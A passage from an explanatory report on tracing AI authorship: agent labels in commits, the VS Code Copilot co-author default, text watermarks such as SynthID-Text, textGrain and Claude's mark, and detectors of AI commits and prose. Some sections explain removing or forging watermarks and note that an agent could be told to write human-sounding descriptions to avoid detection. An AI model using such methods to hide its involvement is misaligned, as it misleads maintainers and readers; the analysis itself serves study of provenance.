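In the early months, the agents ran in terminals on the developers' own computers, used the Git credentials already stored there and added no trailers, though nobody intended to hide them. The team set up separate accounts and trailers for the agents only later. The 28.4% therefore combines an early period with few labels and a later one with more, and a project that configured its agents properly from the first day should do much better. The cause is more useful than the figure as evidence about other projects,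 because any agent that runs on a developer's machine can pick up the developer's credentials in the same way.

The same thing happened in the project's discussions. Reviewers' comments on particular lines of code received 790 replies. GitHub listed 782 of them as coming from user accounts, but agents had posted all 782 with the developers' credentials.

One of the project's safeguards also relied on labels. When agents repaired a pull request automatically, they put a marker such as "[claude-review-fix]" in the first line of the commit message. The repairs stopped after five marked commits in a row, to keep agents from correcting each other indefinitely. Any commit without a marker reset the count, so an unmarked commit from another agent would have had the same effect as a commit from a person.

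### Agent labels on "human" work

The AIDev dataset identifies Copilot and Devin by their own accounts, but it identifies Claude Code only by its trailer, because Claude Code works under the developer's account (Ghaleb, 2026, *AgenTag*). All 458 Claude Code pull requests in the part of the dataset Ghaleb used have the trailer, but this doesn't show how often Claude Code's pull requests carry it. Any without the trailer could not have been included as Claude Code's and could have been counted as human.

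Some of the "human" pull requests did carry AI labels. Ghaleb searched all 6,618 for trailers naming an AI tool, "Generated with" lines, links to agent sessions and similar markers, and found them in 334 (the 5.0% mentioned earlier). He excluded ordinary co-author and sign-off lines, which people add for one another in 14.7% of the "human" pull requests. Including them would have roughly tripled the result.

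The 5.0% is a minimum for AI involvement but not for AI authorship, because a co-author line might refer to an agent that wrote the whole change or one that fixed a typo. Finding any agents that left no marker would require detectors.

The students at Cornell Tech left even fewer labels. Parreira and colleagues found no trailers from coding agents in 23,065 commits from three years of the course, even in 2025. Yet in 66% of that year's active repositories, the students' project descriptions named AI tools, and in 42% they credited a tool with a specific piece of work. The 66% figure is hard to interpret because the students were building interactive devices, and some of the tools they named may have been components. The 42% figure is more informative because it shows that many students were willing to describe what an AI tool had done for them, even though their commits didn't include this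 information.

### False Copilot credits in VS Code

The false Copilot credits from VS Code, mentioned earlier, are an example of the opposite problem, where labels appear where they don't belong. News reports disagree about when the false credits began, partly because Microsoft introduced the feature at one time and turned it on at another.

The feature arrived in March with version 1.110. Microsoft's *February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026) describes a setting called git.addAICoAuthor, which was off by default. A developer could choose "chatAndAgent" to credit Copilot for code from its chat or agent mode, or "all" to include code completions as well. The trailer appeared only on commits made inside VS Code, not on those made from the command line or in other Git programs. TechRadar's March date fits this release, but VS Code did not yet add the credit by default.

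Visual Studio Code began adding Copilot as a Git co-author by default in April. According to It's FOSS, a Linux news site, a Microsoft product manager proposed switching the default from "off" to "all", and a colleague approved and merged the change on April 16. It reached users in version 1.117 on April 22, but Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.117* (2026) doesn't mention it. Microsoft announced it a week later in *Visual Studio Code 1.118* (2026), under the heading "Copilot added as a Git co-author by default", and described the new default as covering "chat and agent workflows", which is narrower than "all".

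After complaints, Microsoft planned to return to opt-in with version 1.119 on May 6, but *Visual Studio Code 1.119* (2026) doesn't mention the change.

The new default explains why developers had the feature without choosing it, but not why some credits were false. Even "all" should add a trailer only when a commit contains AI-generated code, so the software must also have misidentified some commits as containing it. The request to correct the 3GPP repository attributes the problem to a bug in VS Code, while Microsoft's release notes describe only how the feature was supposed to work. Some of the unwelcome credits may have been accurate, since under "all" a single accepted completion was enough to add one.

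A false credit can do harm. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* quotes a developer who feared that the trailer would make them appear to have used an AI tool their company hadn't approved. The engineer who merged the change replied that there was no ill intent, that some customers expected the feature and that many similar tools did the same.

Removing the line afterwards is awkward because correcting an old commit message changes that commit's hash and the hash of every commit after it, so everyone with a copy of the project has to adjust. Many teams will prefer to leave the false credit in place, and any count of Copilot's contributions from those weeks will then include these commits.

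### What a present or missing label shows

A label is good evidence that an AI tool took part in a commit, as long as the software that adds the labels works, but it gives little information about how much the tool did. Suppose the developer in the running example uses VS Code with the co-author setting on. If she commits her 300 lines from the editor, the commit gets a Copilot trailer, which also covers the 50 lines she typed and the 60 she pasted from a different chatbot. VS Code adds no trailer if she commits the same lines from the command line.

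A missing label is weaker evidence that a person made the commit when coverage is lower. In a project where agents and people each made 500 commits, coverage of 28.4%, as in the Lean project, would leave 358 of the agents' commits unlabeled. If there were no false labels, all 500 of the people's commits would be unlabeled too, so an unlabeled commit would have a 42% chance of being an agent's, compared with 50% before checking for a label.

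If labels covered 90% of the agents' commits, only 50 would lack one, and the chance that an unlabeled commit came from an agent would fall to 9%. A missing label would then be useful evidence that a human made the commit. But outside a project like the Lean one, a reader usually can't tell whether coverage is that high.

Low coverage also makes false labels more damaging. If faulty software put an AI label on 5% of the human commits, it would add 25 false labels. With 450 correct labels, 95% of all AI labels would still be right, but with only 142, the share would drop to 85%.

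Coverage can also differ between people in the same project. When an open-source project requires contributors to disclose AI use, only those who follow the rule label their work. Maintainers may then scrutinize honest contributors the most and mistake unlabeled AI work for human work.

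## Watermarks in copied and edited text

When someone copies a paragraph out of a labeled file, the commit trailer or manifest that holds the label isn't copied with it. A text watermark puts the label in the words themselves, as a pattern that readers can't see but a program with the secret key can test for. Copying barely weakens the pattern because the tokens and their order stay the same. Editing the text or adding text from elsewhere weakens it more.

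### How a key affects the choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time. *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* (Raschka, 2026) shows the prompt "The capital of Germany is" entering a model as five numbers: 785, 6722, 315, 9856 and 374. The model returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), "overcast" and "grey" are both likely to follow "The weather today was cold and", and a random number determines which is used.

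With a watermark, the software gets that random number from the key and the text so far:

1. It takes the last few tokens, say four, as the context.
2. It feeds their numbers and the secret key into a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input but is otherwise unpredictable.
3. It uses the output as the seed of a pseudorandom generator, which produces numbers that look random but follow entirely from the seed.
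4. It lets those numbers influence which of the likely tokens it picks.
5. It moves the context along by one token and starts again.

The checker needs neither the model nor the prompt. It recomputes the pseudorandom numbers from the key and each group of preceding tokens in the finished text, then tests whether the tokens agree with those numbers more often than they would by chance. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players use the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves seem random to the players, but someone who knows the digits could recognize the game afterwards.

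### The green-list test

The green-list scheme, published in 2023, is the easiest to analyze. At each step, the software uses the seed to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, then raises the model's scores for all green tokens by a fixed amount before drawing the next token. The same token can be green after one context and red after another.

Let γ be the share of the vocabulary that is green. People who write without the key hit the green list by accident at about that rate. A marked model hits it at some higher rate, p. To test a text of T tokens, the checker counts the green ones, G, and computes:

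z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance variation. Unmarked text scores a z of 0 on average. About 1% of unmarked texts score above 2.33, and about one in 30,000 above 4. The formula treats every token as a separate piece of evidence, so a careful checker counts a repeated phrase only once. Otherwise, a disclaimer that happens to contain many green tokens and appears ten times could push a human-written document over the threshold.

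How far p rises above γ depends on how much choice the model has between tokens. Suppose one green and one red token are equally likely, and the boost raises the green token's chance from 50% to 65%. If the green token had started at 1%, the same boost would raise it only to about 2%. Predictable text therefore carries very little of the watermark, even when the text is long.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

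The green-list scheme changes the model's probabilities slightly. SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and Anthropic adapted for Claude, can avoid this. According to *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026), the software draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities, which compete in a knockout tournament. In each round, the software uses the key and the context to compute a pseudorandom "g-value" for every candidate, and the candidate with the higher value advances.

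Suppose the g-values are either 0 or 1, ties are broken at random, and the four draws after "cold and" are "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "damp". In the first round, the key gives "grey" a 0 and the other two words a 1, so "overcast" beats one "grey" and "damp" beats the other. In the second round, "overcast" gets a 1 and "damp" a 0, so the software writes "overcast". After a different context, the same key could just as easily have favored "grey". Words that the model rates as likely are still more likely to be chosen, because they are drawn more often.

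The checker recomputes the g-values of the tokens in the text and averages them. In this example, unmarked text would average 0.5. When the first round compares two different words, at least one of them has a 1 in three cases out of four, so the winner averages 0.75. When both are the same word, the average is still 0.5. If two words are equally likely, the pair differs half the time, and the overall average is 0.625. If one word has a probability of 99%, the pair differs in only 2% of cases, and the average is 0.505. As with the green list, the key has almost no effect on which word is chosen when one word is nearly certain.

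More tournament rounds make the key's influence stronger. In its "non-distortionary" setting, the tournament leaves the probabilities for any single response unchanged, but answers to the same prompt become more alike if the key never changes. Another setting alters the probabilities and gives a stronger signal.

### Mixing in other text

The green-list test shows most clearly what happens when marked and unmarked text end up in one document. Suppose that a fraction f of the T tokens came from the model, while a person typed the rest. The model's tokens are green at rate p and the person's at rate γ, so the expected number of green tokens is:

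fTp + (1−f)Tγ = γT + fT(p−γ)

Subtracting γT and dividing by the standard deviation gives:

expected z = f(p−γ)√T / √(γ(1−γ))

The developer's release note from the running example has 600 tokens, of which the model wrote 400. With γ = 0.5 and p = 0.65, the model's part should contain 260 green tokens and hers 100. The total is 360, compared with 300 expected by chance. The standard deviation is 12.2, so z is about 4.9. Unmarked text scores that high about one time in two million.

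If the model had written only 200 of the 600 tokens, the expected count would be 330 and z would be about 2.4. About one unmarked text in 140 scores that high. Because the actual count varies around the expected one, a checker with a threshold of 2.33 would almost always find the mark in the first note, but only about 55% of the time in the second.

A detector can also miss a mark when nobody has edited the marked words. The model's 400 tokens have an expected z of 6.0 on their own. If the developer pastes them into a longer document, the number of extra green tokens stays the same while the chance variation grows. The expected z falls to 2.33 at about 2,650 total tokens and to 1.2 in a 10,000-token manual.

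The checker can't work out the model's share from the score without knowing p for that particular text. The note would also get a z of 4.9 if the model had written all 600 tokens at a green rate of 0.60, for instance because the subject left it less choice of words. According to *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), Li Xiang, first author on OpenAI's report on its own text watermark, also says that a mark is a lead for tracing a text and can't establish how much of it is human and how much AI.

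### Why one edit spoils several tokens

Changing a word removes its contribution to the score and changes the context for the words that follow. If the context is four tokens long, the checker computes the wrong lists for the next four tokens, so those tokens match only by chance. After that, the context is intact again and the signal returns.

A token therefore keeps its signal only if it and the four tokens before it are all unchanged. If an editor changes 10% of the tokens at random, the chance of this is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so the edits remove about 41% of the signal. If the editor changes 25% of the tokens, only about 24% of the signal survives.

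| Model's share of the 600-token note | Expected z, unedited | 10% of tokens changed | 25% of tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 tokens | 7.3 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 400 tokens | 4.9 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 200 tokens | 2.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Where the changes fall matters as much as how many there are. If someone rewrites 40 consecutive tokens in a 400-token passage, the checker loses those 40 and the four after them. Forty single changes, spaced well apart, would spoil 200 positions, because each also affects the four tokens after it. Similarly, the figure of 4.9 for the release note applies when the developer's 200 tokens form a single block. If she had instead inserted one word after every second word of the model's, no model token would have its original context, and the expected z would be close to zero even though the token counts would be the same.

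By this estimate, an excerpt loses very little of its watermark, because only its first four tokens lose their context. A scheme with a shorter context survives editing better. With one token of context, 81% of the positions would survive a change to 10% of the tokens. Some schemes use no context and apply a single green list to the whole text. This makes edits less damaging, but Nemecek and colleagues note that it also makes the list easier to reverse engineer.

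### Searching for a marked passage

A checker can partly undo dilution by testing a long document in overlapping pieces. Suppose the model's 400 tokens form one block in the 10,000-token manual. If the checker tests 400-token windows that start every 100 tokens, there are 97 windows, and at least one must contain 350 or more of the marked tokens. That window's expected z is above 5, compared with 1.2 for the whole manual. The search also shows roughly where the passage is, which a label on the whole file cannot do.

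But each extra test is another chance of a false alarm. If a checker ran 25 separate windows at a 1% error rate each, it would flag at least one window in 22% of entirely human documents. To keep the error rate for the whole manual at 1%, it has to allow each of the 97 windows only about 0.01%, which raises the z threshold from 2.33 to about 3.7. The 400-token block is still well above that threshold, but a pasted passage of 100 tokens has an expected z of only 3.0, even in a window that fits it exactly. Trying several window sizes would find more passages of different lengths, but it would also raise the threshold further. Scanning is therefore useful for finding whole pasted pages, but much less useful for finding pasted sentences.

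### What tests have found

OpenAI's watermark, textGrain, dates from October 2026. In Li's example, a sentence could end in "warm" or "cold", each with a probability of 50%. Half of all possible keys would raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half would lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the probability is still 50%, but any one key leaves a bias that a checker can detect. A fixed budget limits how much of the model's randomness the key can use.

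OpenAI set its checker so that about 1% of unmarked texts would trigger it. The checker then found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones. In a separate test of editing, it found the mark in 92% of unedited 400-token passages, 66% after OpenAI replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms, and 17% after it replaced a quarter. These are shares of passages, not surviving positions, so they don't compare directly with the 59% and 24% above, but they show how little margin there is. If scores vary roughly as z does, a 92% detection rate at this threshold implies an average z of only about 3.7. If that average were halved, the checker would find about a third of the passages.

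Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that detection rates were "substantially lower" for mathematics, where the wording is less flexible. OpenAI also reported that textGrain did at least as well as the other methods it had tried, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures for the comparison.

Nemecek and colleagues independently tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, also with a 1% error rate. On prose, their checker found the mark in 39% of 200-token passages and 56% to 59% of 400-token ones. This is far below OpenAI's result for textGrain, but the difference isn't a sound basis for ranking the two schemes because the models and subjects were different, and Nemecek and colleagues used the mildest setting and the simplest scoring method. Still, the lower figures suggest that a company's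 own results on favorable text are a poor guide to what an outsider would find.

The watermark was almost undetectable in code. Nemecek and colleagues measured how well watermarked code could be separated from unwatermarked code, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Code scored 0.55 on one model and 0.57 on the other. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical character for character with and without the watermark, and most programs were short. The watermark did little harm to the code. The share of programs that passed their tests hardly changed on Gemma and fell by three percentage points on Llama.

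In the running example, a watermark might be detectable in the release note but is very unlikely to be in the 220 lines that AI systems wrote outright, including the 60 pasted lines that the edit log missed. If those lines averaged ten tokens each and their tokens were green at a rate of 0.51, the whole 300-line commit would have an expected z of 0.8. United Nations University points out that a standard formatter can scramble whatever signal survives in the tokens.

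Paraphrasing weakens a watermark more than scattered edits do. When a second model rewords a text, it keeps some phrases and replaces most of the rest, so the signal per token drops sharply and a checker needs a much longer passage. Translation generally removes the watermark altogether, since none of the original tokens remain. Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* cites a warning from Google that translation can greatly reduce confidence in SynthID-Text's results, and a 2024 study in which translation brought detection of three other watermarks close to random guessing in some cases.

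Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, study how much editing a watermark can survive. They model human editing and mixing much as the formula above does, with a fraction of positions keeping the mark and the rest becoming random. Since z grows with f√T, longer texts make detection easier only if the surviving fraction shrinks more slowly than 1/√T. They prove that textGrain has this limit when the model has plenty of choice. When the text is predictable, the limit is stricter, and no test can detect textGrain in some heavily edited texts where an older scheme, in which the key fully determines each token, would still be detectable. The proof applies as texts grow very long, so it gives no detection rate for a page or two.

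Another, stronger theoretical result, cited by Nemecek and colleagues, is that someone who can judge a text's quality and generate rewrites can in principle remove any watermark that preserves quality. Within a week of Anthropic's announcement, more than ten thousand GitHub users had starred a program that supposedly removed Claude's watermark, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

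### Forged marks

A watermark can also appear in text that the model didn't write. Researchers call this "spoofing", and they call removing a watermark "scrubbing". A forger could use a false watermark to make a company's model seem responsible for a threat or a libel, or to make it look as if a chatbot wrote a student's own essay.

The simplest forgery does not require the key. Someone takes a genuine watermarked text and changes a few words, perhaps adding a "not" to a piece of medical advice. The edit disrupts the watermark at only a few positions, so the checker will still find it and correctly indicate that the model produced most of the tokens, even though the model never gave that advice. Any watermark that survives light editing has this weakness, because the checker cannot identify which words changed.

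A more ambitious forger tries to learn the pattern by collecting many outputs from a marked model and noting which tokens follow a given context more often than usual. When the context is one token, the same contexts recur often, so the favored tokens are fairly easy to estimate. Longer contexts repeat less often, which makes the pattern harder to learn but also makes the mark easier to damage by editing. *Enhancing LLM Watermark Resilience Against Both Scrubbing and Spoofing Attacks*, a 2025 paper on this trade-off, reports a design that resists both attacks better than the green-list scheme it was compared with, with a much larger gain against forgery than against removal. The European Commission's (2026) criteria for judging techniques include how hard a mark is to learn and forge, and how well it survives editing.

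Public access to a checker would help forgers too, since they could submit one version after another and keep the changes that raised the score. People trying to remove a mark could keep the changes that lowered it. This is one argument for restricting checkers, and *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) discusses why AI companies guard them and the keys so closely. However, if checkers are restricted, a person whose own writing triggers a false alarm can't run the test herself. Cryptographers have proposed schemes in which anyone can verify a mark with a public key but only the holder of a separate secret key can create one.

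### Claude's watermark

Anthropic announced on August 11, 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text, according to Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*. The watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, and users can't turn it off. Anthropic introduced it to comply with the EU's AI Act but applies it worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region.

The mark has since spread to older models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support it, from Claude Opus 3 to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The software applies the mark as the model generates text, so it should be present in text from the chat app, Claude Code and the API, and in text from the newer models when customers use them through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

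Six of the older Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, may not carry the watermark reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how freely the model picks less likely tokens. The exception is small, but companies that build products on Claude do change those settings, and their readers would have no way of knowing about the change.

Anthropic explains that proofreading by Claude leaves very little of the watermark in the text. When Claude corrects only the grammar and punctuation of a page, it produces every token of the corrected version, but nearly all of them repeat what the person wrote. The model has no real choice at those points, so the key can't influence them. If it made free choices for 20 tokens of a 600-token note, the expected z in the green-list test would be about 0.2. A watermark therefore works better in this case than a search of the provider's stored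 outputs.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* warns that press releases could acquire an AI signature when staff use Claude only to clean up, translate or format them. The warning is right about translation, because Claude chooses every word and the result carries a full mark even if a person wrote the original and checked each sentence. It is probably too strong for light corrections, but "clean up" can mean anything from fixing commas to rewriting paragraphs, and nobody outside Anthropic has measured how much editing it takes for the mark to show. Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for text that a person wrote and a model then edited. The usual 1% error rate applies only to text with no mark.

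Code, like proofread text, carries little of the watermark because much of it has to be exact. A variable name has to match its declaration, and a missing bracket breaks the program. Anthropic doesn't apply the watermark where an exact output is necessary, so most of the watermark in code is in comments and other arbitrary choices. Anthropic hasn't disclosed how predictable a token has to be before the watermark switches off, or what share of Claude's code is unpredictable enough to be watermarked.

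Even a strong result doesn't show who wrote a text, because the checker only counts word choices that agree with the key. Suppose the developer had drafted the 400 tokens of her release note herself, with all the facts and in the right order, and asked Claude to rewrite every sentence. Claude would have chosen nearly as many words as if it had written the note from a one-line request, and the two versions would score about the same. Anthropic acknowledges that the mark can't separate "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this". On the scales that Xexéo proposes, the first is mostly Generation and the second mostly Form, and the checker measures neither.

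A mark also doesn't identify the person who used the model. Some watermarks can carry a short message, such as an account number, but the published version of SynthID-Text can't, and Anthropic states that nothing in its mark or key identifies a user, organization or conversation. Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's statement. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a company could give each customer a separate key and trace a text by checking which key matches, and no external test would reveal this.

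Few people can test for the mark, because the checker is in private preview. Anthropic accepts applications from public authorities such as regulators and the police, from journalists and fact-checkers, from schools, universities and independent researchers, and from civil society groups in the EU. Selected businesses that have to verify the marks on their own Claude output can also use it. A maintainer who receives a suspicious pull request, or a teacher without an institution's backing, can't use it yet, though Anthropic plans to widen access.

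### Other companies' text watermarks

By December 2026, three of the largest AI companies had announced text watermarks for their own models.

| Company | Method | Where it applies | Who can test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini's consumer products, since 2024 | No public tool for deployed text as of September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Version of SynthID-Text | Supported Claude models, worldwide | Approved organizations and selected businesses |
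| OpenAI | textGrain | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible EU users; optional for some models in the programming interface | Approved researchers and expert organizations |

Google has the longest record of watermarking text. It compared nearly twenty million live Gemini responses and found that users rated marked and unmarked answers alike, though it ran the study itself and published only combined results. Information Age reports that Google marks most of its AI-generated text. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026), the company also names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in using SynthID, but SynthID covers images, audio and video as well as text, so partners do not necessarily use it for text. OpenAI's *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), for example, describes SynthID marks on images, and OpenAI later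 developed its own method for text.

OpenAI had built a text watermark years earlier but said in 2024 that it was holding it back because people could easily remove the mark, even a low error rate would wrongly flag a great deal of text given how much its models produce, and the burden would fall hardest on people who rely on AI to write in a second language. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, from October 5, 2026, still calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. Over the following weeks, the company began rolling out the watermark to ChatGPT and Codex in the EU and left it off by default everywhere else. If the developer wrote her release note with ChatGPT, whether the 400 tokens carry a mark might therefore depend on whether she was in the EU.

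Microsoft and Meta are among about 190 organizations that have signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI content. The code accepts watermarking as one of several techniques and makes an exception for very short text. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* puts the threshold at 200 tokens. Signing the code therefore doesn't establish whether or how a company watermarks text from its own models. Claude's output carries Anthropic's mark when customers use it through Microsoft's cloud, so a mark doesn't always identify the company that delivered the text.

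Each company has its own key and there is no shared checker, so someone who wants to know whether any AI system was involved has to run a separate test for each provider. Five tests, each with a 1% false positive rate, would together flag about 5% of unmarked texts. Text that has passed through two models is even harder to trace. If a writer has ChatGPT reword a paragraph from Claude, Claude's mark fades and OpenAI's may replace it, so the tests could identify the model that reworded the paragraph but miss the one that drafted it. If the writer instead uses an open-weight model on their own computer, with no watermark switched on, there may be no mark left to find.

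## Detecting AI authorship from finished text or code

Without a log, a label or a watermark key, the finished text or code is the only evidence left. A detector scores how closely it resembles AI-made material. Some detectors run a text through a language model and measure how predictable each token is, because models tend to choose likelier words than people do. Others, including the commercial products Pangram and GPTZero, are classifiers trained on labeled examples of human and AI writing. The user must then choose a threshold score above which to flag the work as AI-made. A lower threshold catches more AI text but also flags more human text.

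Researchers often summarize a detector's quality by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen AI item above a randomly chosen human one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) measured 14 simple style features in texts by people and by eight language models. Two features best distinguished the AI texts across most models and subjects: they used a wider range of words and used them more evenly. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, a basic classifier using these features was right 92% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 79% for GPT-OSS 120B, the most human-like of the eight models, and, in a separate test, for GPT-5.4-mini.

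Mixed authorship is harder to detect, partly because AI editing leaves a different trace from AI writing. When Shan and colleagues had three of the models edit human texts, the texts used their words slightly less evenly than before, and the share of content words, such as nouns and verbs, dropped sharply. The classifier separated edited text from fully AI-written text about as well as it separated human text from AI text (AUCs of 0.98 and 0.97), so edited text does not fall halfway between human and AI writing. It separated edited text from human text less well (0.80). A detector trained only on fully AI-written text may therefore miss AI editing.

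### The October 2026 study of 7.8 million commits

*Agent or Human?* tests whether a detector can find agents' commits once their labels are gone. The researchers collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 public repositories, covering three periods between 2020 and August 2026. They identified commits by Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules from the agents' accounts, and those by Claude Code from its trailer in the commit message. After removing other automated accounts, they counted commits with no recognized AI label as human.

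They then masked the labels by deleting every line that credited an agent, said a tool had generated the code, linked to the tool's website or came from its maker's template. They replaced any remaining tool names with a placeholder. For the detector that reads individual words, they also removed file paths, all co-author trailers and the "Initial plan" lines that Copilot often writes. In one comparison, leaving in the trailers and "Initial plan" lines raised that detector's AUC for Copilot from 0.737 to 0.907, because it was partly recognizing leftover labels.

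The main test used 2.7 million recent commits, 5.9% of them by agents, from repositories that the detectors hadn't seen in training. The word-based detector had the highest AUC, 0.859. Another detector, which used 32 measurements such as the length of the commit message and the number of changed lines, scored 0.792.

An AUC of 0.859 means that, given one agent commit and one human commit, the detector would rank them correctly 86% of the time. But a maintainer has a long list of commits, most of them human, and has to decide about each one. Two other measures describe this task better. Precision is the share of flagged commits that really came from an agent, and recall is the share of agent commits that the detector flags. At the threshold the researchers selected, the word-based detector had a precision of 0.332, the best in the main test, and a recall of 0.497. For every 1,000 commits,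 that gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent commits | 29 | 30 | 59 |
| Human commits | 59 | 882 | 941 |
| Total | 88 | 912 | 1,000 |

Two out of three flags are wrong, although the detector flags only about 6% of the human commits. This is because the base rate, the share of agent commits in the collection, is low. There are 16 human commits for every agent commit, so flagging about 6% of the human commits produces more flags than flagging 50% of the agent commits. If half of the 1,000 commits had come from agents, the same detector would have flagged 249 correctly and 31 wrongly, a precision of 89%.

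The study also shows that precision can rise as an agent's share of commits grows, even if the detector does not improve. One detector, trained only on commits from June 2025, had 3% precision for Claude Code when Claude Code made 0.3% of the test commits. By August 2026, Claude Code made 10.8% of the test commits and the detector's precision had risen to 32%, although it was no better at ranking the commits.

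Some of the 59 "wrong" flags may be correct, because many agent commits carry no label, as in the Lean project, and the "human" group probably includes some of them. The real precision could therefore be higher than 33%. But commits with masked labels may differ from those whose developers chose to hide the agent's role, so the researchers don't know in which direction their results are biased.

### What the commit detectors pick up

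Most of the signal comes from the length of the commit message and the size of the change. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message has 73 words, compared with 10 for the median human message. A detector given only the message's word count and the numbers of changed lines and files had an AUC of 0.789, almost the same as that of the detector with 32 measurements.

The code itself was much less informative. The word-based detector's AUC fell to 0.716 when given only the changed code. When the researchers compared Claude Code's commits with human commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month, the AUC fell from 0.860 to 0.600, even with commit messages included.

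If the developer in the running example wrote a ten-word message for her 300 lines, such a detector would lose its best clue, even though AI systems wrote at least 220 of the lines. A colleague who writes long, careful messages would look more like an agent. People's messages have also become longer since 2020, so the difference between their messages and those of agents may shrink.

Detectors also did poorly on agents they hadn't seen in training. When the training data contained no Claude Code commits, the word-based detector had an AUC of 0.524 at telling them from human commits, hardly better than guessing. The detector with the 32 measurements had an AUC of 0.702, but at the threshold chosen for the other agents it detected only one in 200 Claude Code commits. Results were similar for Copilot, with AUCs of 0.630 and 0.706. The 32-measurement detector's AUCs for Cursor, Devin and Jules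 were about 0.9, but these are based on few commits, only 75 for Devin.

A detector's performance can change from month to month, even for a familiar agent. The AUC for Copilot, using the detector trained on data from June 2025, fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 by August. The share of Copilot's commits containing traces of its usual template also fell and then rose over roughly the same period. Someone using this detector to track Copilot's activity could have mistaken a change in formatting for a change in use.

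### Why AgenTag's scores look better

AgenTag, Ghaleb's detector for pull requests, separates agents' work from people's with an F1 score of 0.89. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. Using only the title and description of the pull request, AgenTag scored 0.85, or 0.81 when tested on repositories that weren't in its training data.

Some of AgenTag's advantage is real, because a pull request contains more text than a commit. The pull request's description explains the whole change, and AgenTag can also use all the commit messages together. As in the commit study, the code added little.

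The rest of the difference comes from how Ghaleb tested the detector. Agents made half of the pull requests, so the detector had far fewer chances to flag a person wrongly. If agents had made only 59 of every 1,000 pull requests, and the detector classified 89% of both agents' and people's pull requests correctly, it would flag 53 by agents and 104 by people. Its precision would be 34%, about the same as in the commit study, though it would find many more of the agents' contributions.

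The reported F1 also averages the scores for identifying agents' work and people's work. When most of the material is human, this average can be high even if precision on agents' work is poor. In the commit study, the word-based detector's average F1 was 0.919 on the full test set, although two-thirds of its flags were wrong. On an equal mix of agent and human commits, the best score was 0.780, close to the 0.769 that Ghaleb reports for AgenTag using only commit messages.

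AgenTag is more convincing for ranking material. Ghaleb used a version of it to score the 6,618 supposedly human pull requests after removing any explicit AI markers. It gave 87 of them a probability above 0.9 of coming from an agent. Of those 87, 39% had originally contained a marker, compared with 5.0% of the whole group, so the highest-scoring pull requests were a good place to look for mislabeled work. A developer who wants to avoid detection could still tell the agent, in a file such as CLAUDE.md, to write plain, human-sounding descriptions.

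### AI-polished and human-edited prose

Prose detectors have more text to analyze than commit detectors, but light AI editing can sharply raise their error rates. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) had five language models polish 300 human-written texts to different degrees and tested twelve detectors on the results. Most of the detectors wrongly flagged 1% to 8% of the unedited texts as AI-written. After GPT-4o made minimal changes, they flagged 10% to 75%. The amount of editing often made little difference. For example, one detector flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% with major polishing.

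More recent commercial detectors do better. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested such detectors in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They started with 3,499 peer reviews of scientific papers, all written in 2017 or earlier, before chatbots could have helped, and had language models polish the reviews or write new ones. Pangram correctly identified 98.3% of the fully AI-written reviews, and GPTZero identified 95.8%.

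| Detector | Study | Unmixed human text labeled AI | AI-polished human text labeled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLTR | Saha and Feizi | 6.8% | 41% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Saha and colleagues | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| Pangram | Saha and colleagues | 0% | 3.1% |
| GPTZero | Saha and colleagues | 1% | 3.4% |

The two studies used different texts, models and kinds of polishing, so only rows from the same study are directly comparable. The rate also depends on which model did the polishing. Pangram's rate ranged from 0.5% with GPT-5 to 5.5% with one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

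Whether these flags are errors depends on the rules for reviewers. Many conferences and journals let reviewers use AI to improve their wording but not to supply the content, so a reviewer whose polished review is labeled "AI" may have done nothing wrong. Under a complete ban, it matters more when a detector labels a polished review "human", which Pangram did for 75% of them and GPTZero for only 11%. GPTZero labeled most of the rest "mixed". Two reviewers who used AI in the same way could therefore receive different verdicts because their conferences used different detectors.

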